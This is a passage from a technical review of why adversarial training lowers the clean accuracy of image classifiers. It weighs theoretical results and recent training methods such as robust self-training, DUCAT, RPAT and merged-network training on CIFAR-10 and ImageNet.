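Morris and colleagues proved that, within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Dividing ε by 100 therefore divides the bound by 100 in the smooth case and by 10 in the case with corners. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions, which shrinks too slowly to be useful for images. With 3,072 dimensions, dividing ε by 100 reduces that bound by only 0.15%.

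The result describes how far the boundary moves, and one can estimate the effect on accuracy from that distance. At the most accurate boundary, both classes are equally likely, so a small move exchanges errors on one class for almost as many on the other, and the extra error grows with the square of the distance. In Dobriban and colleagues' example with a rare class, an attack limit of 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points. With a limit of 0.05, the boundary moves by 0.036 and clean accuracy falls by about 0.01 points.

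The theorem assumes two classes with smoothly varying densities and a clear crossover between them, and a classifier that can draw any boundary. Morris and colleagues contrast this freedom with Tsipras and colleagues' result and describe that result as a conflict among linear classifiers. But Tsipras and colleagues' main theorem covers every classifier, so a more flexible model would not remove the conflict in their data.

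The two results are compatible because they treat ε differently. For a fixed number of weak features, Tsipras and colleagues' theorem stops applying once ε is below 2η. With more features, however, each can be weaker and their average can still be accurate. With 10,000 features, an ε of 0.04 was enough to reverse an average that was right 97.7% of the time, and with a million features, 0.004 would be enough. The constant in Morris and colleagues' theorem also typically grows with the number of dimensions.

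With a finite training set, the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that would be more than 10^6,900 images. The theorem shows that the forced loss disappears as ε approaches zero, but not whether 8/255 is small enough. That depends on how many weak features photographs contain and how much accuracy those features add.

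## The argument that limited data, models and training methods cause it

The rival explanation is that robust training lowers clean accuracy today because it fails to find a classifier that is both robust and as accurate as the best ordinary one, even though the data allow one. There may be too few examples, the models may be unable to represent such a classifier, or the training methods may lead to a worse one.

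The usual evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust is human vision. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) argues that people are both almost by definition, because researchers normally choose perturbations too small for a person to notice. The large distances between classes in image datasets are weaker evidence of this. However, people are less accurate than the best networks on CIFAR-10. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, people misclassified more than a tenth of 2,629 images before any attack, so their clean accuracy on the whole test set was at most about 97.4%. The best undefended networks reach 99.5%. Human vision therefore shows that a robust classifier can be very accurate, but not that it can match an undefended network.

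### How correct examples can raise the clean error

Adversarial training adds perturbed examples with correct labels. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that these examples can harm a model even when it is able to learn the true function. They used linear regression with three features, noiseless labels, and perturbations that never change the right answer. The true weights have no error on clean or perturbed inputs, so nothing in the data forces a trade-off.

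Suppose the true weights are (2, 0, 2) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learning rule picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, (0, 0, 2).

Now suppose an attacker can add (1, 1, −1) to any input or subtract it. The true answer stays the same, because 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. Adding it to the training example gives (1, 1, 0), which also has the label 2. To fit both examples, the first two weights must add up to 2, and the smallest solution splits this equally, giving weights of (1, 1, 2).

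The effect on the clean error depends on how much each feature varies. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 1 for the first and 9 for the second. The original model's first weight is too small by 2, so its average squared error is 2² × 1 = 4. The new model's first weight is too small by 1 and its second is too large by 1, so its error is 1² × 1 + 1² × 9 = 10.

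| Training | Weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 14.4 |
| With the perturbed example | (1, 1, 2) | 10 | 10 |
| Robust self-training | (1.8, 0.2, 2) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The perturbed example makes the model robust, since the attacker can no longer change its predictions, but more than doubles the clean error. It fixes the sum of the first two weights without showing how to divide it, and the learning rule then puts too much weight on a feature that varies a lot. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in general, this extra example raises the clean error when

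$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the first two true weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances of their features. Here the two sides are 18 and 6. If both variances were 1, the perturbed example would lower the clean error from 4 to 2.

One more training example, such as (1, 0, 0) with the label 2, would determine all the weights and eliminate both errors, so the loss here is due entirely to a shortage of data.

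### What robust self-training recovers

Robust self-training, the method Carmon and colleagues used to add unlabelled images, also solves the problem in the example. Its linear version is limited to weights that fit the labelled data and that the attacker cannot exploit. Among these, it picks the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's.

The unlabelled inputs show how much each feature varies, so the method minimises w₁² + 9w₂² subject to w₁ + w₂ = 2, which gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2. The error falls to 0.4, with or without an attack.

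Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this setting, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes that the true function is linear, the labels have no noise, perturbations never change the answer, and unlabelled data are unlimited. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports a similar result for a curve-fitting problem in which the true function is a staircase. A straight line fits the overall trend well, but a robust model must also be flat around each training point, and with few points this makes it fit poorly elsewhere. Self-training removed most of the resulting increase in error.

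On CIFAR-10, it removed less than half. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same 500,000 unlabelled images as Carmon and colleagues, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They tested with a 20-step gradient attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
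| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them, a loss about 40% smaller. Comparing the robust self-trained network with the ordinary one in the first row gives a loss of only 3.4 points, but this understates the loss because the robust network was trained on more data.

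The results with more labelled data also fit this explanation. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues added labelled images, and self-training helped about three times as much when labels were scarce as when they were plentiful. Robust training against rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy even without self-training, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

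The best objection to the data explanation is that more examples can't help if attacked inputs really look like another class. Raghunathan and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that perturbations don't change the correct answer. That assumption fails in Tsipras and colleagues' data. Chen and colleagues' theorems cover other cases in which more data doesn't close the gap.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network was trained with 500 million generated samples, but its clean accuracy was still almost 6 points below that of the best undefended model. More real photographs might reduce that loss further, since the samples came from an imperfect generator. A shortage of data clearly causes part of the loss, but these experiments can't show what causes the rest.

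### Whether robust classifiers must be more complex

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proposes that robust classification may need a more complex classifier than ordinary classification does. If current models are complex enough only for the ordinary task, they will lose accuracy under robust training even with unlimited data.

Nakkiran constructed two examples. In one, the label y is +1 or −1, and every coordinate equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. With 40,000 coordinates, the sum averages 800 when y is +1, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign almost always matches y. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000.

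A linear classifier with equal weights can resist this attack only by using very few coordinates. With three coordinates, its clean accuracy is 51.5% and its robust accuracy is 13%. With one coordinate, both are 51%. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has a substantial robust error on this data. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate, as in Schmidt and colleagues' similar model, is almost always right on both clean and attacked inputs. No number of examples would make a linear classifier robust, so the obstacle here is the type of classifier.

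Rounding adds very little complexity, but Nakkiran's other example shows that robustness can require far more. Suppose an input consists of 100 random bits and one weak coordinate that reveals the label. The label is also a fixed function of the bits, with no pattern. An ordinary classifier can read the weak coordinate and always be right. If an attacker erases that coordinate, the classifier has to compute the label from the bits, which could require a lookup table with 2^100 entries, or about 10^30. Nakkiran proved that, for suitable functions, any classifier that uses less than exponential computation does hardly better than guessing under attack.

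Both examples assume that a robust classifier exists and show only that complexity could be the obstacle. Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests that real tasks might instead be too hard for networks of a particular size.

Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled data, and Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly. These points don't fully answer Nakkiran, because a lookup table would also fit the training images but be useless on new ones.

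Experiments on network size have had mixed results. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks couldn't learn when trained on adversarial inputs, so a network can be too small. Among large networks, though, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best robust accuracy with a much smaller model and more data, which suggests that size was not the main obstacle for networks of that scale.

A harder training task can also reduce robustness. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) found that classifiers robustly trained to separate more classes did worse under attack on the same two-class test. In separate classifiers trained only on clean examples, adding classes either didn't change clean accuracy or raised it slightly. The paper measures complexity by the number of output classes rather than parameters, so the result doesn't contradict Nakkiran.

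### The "no free lunch" theorem

Papernot and colleagues also proved a link between complexity and resilience, which they called a "no free lunch" theorem. They start with a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. An attack is effective against the family if even its best member, chosen with full knowledge of the attack, has a higher loss on the attacked data than the best member has on ordinary data. The difference between the two losses is α. If r is the best loss on ordinary data and an attacker is present with probability q, then every classifier in the family satisfies

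$$\text{average loss}\ge r+q\alpha$$

If the ordinary error is 5%, α is 20 percentage points and an attacker is present 10% of the time, the average error is at least 7%. More data can't lower this bound, because it holds even for the best member of the family.

A richer family can do better. Papernot and colleagues proved that if its best loss is lower by at least β, whatever the data, some member has an average loss below r + qα − β. With a β of 3 percentage points, that loss would be under 4%. They suggest enriching the family with larger neural networks, extra features or combinations of several classifiers.

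The theorem assumes enough data to train a classifier from the richer family without overfitting, and an attacker who keeps using an attack designed for the simpler family. If the attacker finds an attack that is effective against the richer family, the lower bound applies to that family too. The benefit of richness is also largely built into its definition. No family can meet that definition if it is taken literally, because the simpler family already makes no errors on very easy data, which leaves nothing to improve.

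The bounds apply to an average over ordinary and attacked data. They don't imply that accuracy on ordinary data has to fall, so the theorem supports a trade-off less strongly than its name suggests.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, offer a more specific measure of complexity. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n training examples. They proved that a smooth fit, whose output changes only gradually as the input changes, needs about n × d parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a model with p parameters, the steepest slope is at least roughly

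$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

if one ignores constants and logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. That is more than the 85 million weights in ViT-B, and about 3,000 times as many as the number of training images.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise, that the model fits the training labels more closely than this noise justifies, and that the model's parameters are not extremely large. It also assumes that the inputs are spread out roughly like a high-dimensional bell curve. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the real requirement is probably much lower than 154 million.

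Robustness also does not strictly require a smooth fit, because a classifier can have a steep slope in a region that no attacker can reach from real data. The theorem gives a number of parameters that is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit, so a network with that many may still learn a very uneven function. The theorem supports the idea that robust models need to be larger, but it does not establish how much clean accuracy a smaller model must lose.

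### Redesigned training objectives

Even if a robust classifier exists and fits in a network of practical size, it could take too long to find. Nakkiran cites an example by Bubeck and colleagues in which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs is hard in this way. Most researchers have looked for correctable faults in adversarial training.

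Each proposed correction tests one explanation for the loss of accuracy. If the explanation is right, the correction should raise clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argue that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary too far from the data in some directions. Their method adds deliberately mislabelled examples beyond the usual attack limit to pull the boundary back. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the method's accuracy as 84.90% on clean images and 49.08% under attack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for the paper's own PGD-trained network. The improvement of about 2 points on each measure is only a rough guide, because the two networks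 had different training settings.

### An extra class for attacked images

Wang and colleagues blame the requirement that a clean image and its attacked version belong to the same class. They trained networks with four methods and found that, for more than 80% of test images, either all four networks resisted the attack or all four failed. They conclude that the requirement is too strict for some images. The agreement between networks could equally mean that some images are ambiguous or unlike anything in the training set.

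The DUCAT training method gives every class a "dummy" partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. During the last part of training, a clean cat image is labelled 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", while an attacked cat image is labelled 100% "dummy cat". When the trained network predicts "dummy cat", the system converts the prediction to "cat".

Adding DUCAT to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 58.61%. The robust accuracy figures come from AutoAttack, which is poorly suited to testing this defence, so they may overstate the gain of nearly 12 points, which would be extraordinary without extra data. AutoAttack counts an attack as successful when any output scores higher than the correct class. On a cat image, the easiest output to raise is usually "dummy cat", so the attack can stop there. The system then converts "dummy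 cat" back to "cat", and the image is counted as correctly classified.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) makes this criticism and argues that testing with standard attacks severely overestimates the robustness of such defences. A suitable attack would treat both "cat" and "dummy cat" as correct and try to lower both scores.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the network except which dummy class belongs to which ordinary class. This weakens the security claim, because they acknowledge that an attacker could work out the pairs by querying the system. They also tested attacks aimed at randomly chosen classes, which partly avoid this problem. Under those attacks, DUCAT lowered the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network from 73.02% to 70.23%, but made almost no difference on average across the four training methods.

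DUCAT's gain in clean accuracy is still valid because it doesn't depend on the attack. But DUCAT may have gained that accuracy only by losing robustness, and its published robust accuracy isn't enough to rule this out. Adding DUCAT to TRADES, however, lowered clean accuracy from 79.67% to 77.74%.

### Conflicting gradients

Many versions of adversarial training minimise a weighted average of the losses on clean and attacked images. Each loss has its own gradient with respect to the network's weights, and the two can point in conflicting directions. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, later presented at the 2025 British Machine Vision Conference, argue that this conflict leaves the network in a poor compromise. They measure it as

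$$\mu=\|g_c\|_2\,\|g_a\|_2\,(1-\cos\phi)$$

where g_c and g_a are the clean and adversarial gradients and φ is the angle between them. They proved an upper bound on μ that grows with the square of the attack limit. An upper bound alone doesn't show that the conflict itself grows, but in an experiment with a linear classifier for handwritten 1s and 2s, μ grew almost as the theory suggests, while both kinds of accuracy fell.

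Their method limits the angle between the update and the clean gradient. If the adversarial gradient exceeds that limit, the method adds enough of the clean gradient to bring the update within it. If the two gradients already agree closely, the method uses the clean gradient alone.

Suppose the clean gradient is (1, 0), the adversarial gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), and the chosen limit is a cosine of 0.8. The usual equal average is (0.2, 0.4), which lowers both losses slightly. The new method instead uses (1.07, 0.8), which lowers the clean loss much more but, to a first approximation, leaves the adversarial loss unchanged because the step is at right angles to the adversarial gradient. If the two gradients pointed further apart, the step would raise the adversarial loss.

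Xue and colleagues say they prioritize clean accuracy, and they report better combinations of clean and robust accuracy on several datasets and network designs than the weighted average gives. Putting more weight on the clean loss would also raise clean accuracy, so the results support their diagnosis only if the method beats the best that any fixed weighting can achieve. They also argue that their method prevents training from stalling when the two gradients are exactly opposite and equally long, but their formula gives a zero update in that case too.

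### Smoother outputs and weaker attacks near the boundary

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that attacks changed a robust network's output scores less on the images it misclassified than on those it classified correctly. Researchers had generally assumed that the network had not learned the misclassified images well enough. Wang and Liu conclude that training puts too much emphasis on keeping the scores constant, which leaves the boundary in the wrong place. Another explanation is that an image already close to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, needs little or no change in its scores to be misclassified.

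RPAT encourages a classifier's scores to change steadily as an attack alters an image. An image halfway between the clean and attacked versions should get scores halfway between theirs.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) first identified training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack a tenth of the usual size could make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable strength raised clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images reduced robustness considerably. Full-strength training attacks on images very close to the boundary therefore seem to lower clean accuracy while adding little robustness.

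Their method, RAAT, uses weaker attacks on those images. It also blends two attacked versions of each image and trains the network to match the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked versions. The table shows both methods added to PGD training and to ReBAT, a stronger recent method. The ReBAT results use a slightly different network, PreActResNet-18.

| Base method | Measure | Base method alone | With RPAT | With RAAT |
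|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Clean accuracy | 82.92% | 83.20% | 83.69% |
| PGD | Robust accuracy | 46.74% | 48.00% | 47.94% |
| ReBAT | Clean accuracy | 82.09% | 82.63% | 82.76% |
| ReBAT | Robust accuracy | 50.72% | 51.00% | 51.65% |

Nearly all of these gains are below 1.3 points, and the clean accuracy gains are below 0.8. RPAT's gain on ReBAT is especially uncertain, because *Robust Alignment*, a paper with the same lead author, lists the combination at 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy, almost the same as ReBAT alone. RAAT barely beats an older method that encourages consistent predictions, which scored 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy.

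The results also vary with the base method. When Wang and Liu added RPAT to MART, which puts extra weight on misclassified examples, clean accuracy fell from 77.93% to 75.44% and robust accuracy rose by only 0.33 points. On CIFAR-100, RPAT raised the clean accuracy of PGD training by 1.66 points and lowered its robust accuracy by 0.14 points. Both diagnoses may be partly right, but correcting the problems they identify leaves most of the accuracy loss in place.

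### Training separate networks and merging them

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist++* that a single network learns badly when it is trained for both clean and robust accuracy at every step. Their method trains two copies of the same network, one on clean images and one on attacked images, and each can have its own learning rate and other settings. A third copy keeps a running average of their weights. After an initial period, the method regularly replaces the weights of the first two copies with this average so that they don't drift too far apart. Only the averaged network is kept at the end, so the final classifier is no larger than an ordinary one.

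The comparison with a weighted average of the two losses tests the diagnosis well, because both methods have the same two goals. WRN-32-10 is a larger network.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WRN-32-10, clean | WRN-32-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| Average of clean and adversarial losses | 87.34% | 40.06% | 89.27% | 44.81% |
| Separate networks, merged | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

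Averaging the losses raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy, as expected from a trade-off. Training separate copies improves both. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy rises by 4.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.7, so the original PGD network was not at the limit of what the data allow.

Some of the gain in robust accuracy probably comes from averaging the weights. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, weight averaging alone raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by about 6 points, though it lowered clean accuracy by 3. The improvement in clean accuracy is therefore harder to explain by weight averaging and is better evidence that separate training helps. Wang, Mo and colleagues prove that the merged network has low error if the separate ones learn well, but the proof assumes convex losses, which deep networks don't have.

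### How much the redesigns recover

RPAT, RAAT and the merged networks produce ordinary classifiers without an extra conversion step, so AutoAttack suits them better than it suits DUCAT. But their main results come from AutoAttack's default version, not from strong adaptive attacks designed against each method. RPAT and RAAT encourage the network's outputs to change steadily, which should make gradients more useful to an attacker, so gradient masking seems unlikely. An adaptive attack could still erase gains of a point or less.

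The merged networks raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.32% to 89.09%. An ordinary ResNet-18 scores about 95%, so this recovers a little under half of the lost clean accuracy. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the same method raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy from 34.96% to 35.88%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76%, so this recovers only about an eighth of the lost clean accuracy.

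Such results disprove, at least on small images, the claim that earlier methods had already reduced the accuracy loss as far as possible. They don't show that the loss can be eliminated, because none of the redesigned networks is as accurate as an undefended one. *VanillaBench* found the same of nearly all the older defended models it compared. A network that matched the best undefended accuracy and kept high robust accuracy under adaptive attacks would show that the loss is avoidable. Showing that it is unavoidable on photographs would require proving a limit for every classifier, as Tsipras and colleagues did for their artificial data, and nobody knows the true distribution of photographs well enough to do that.
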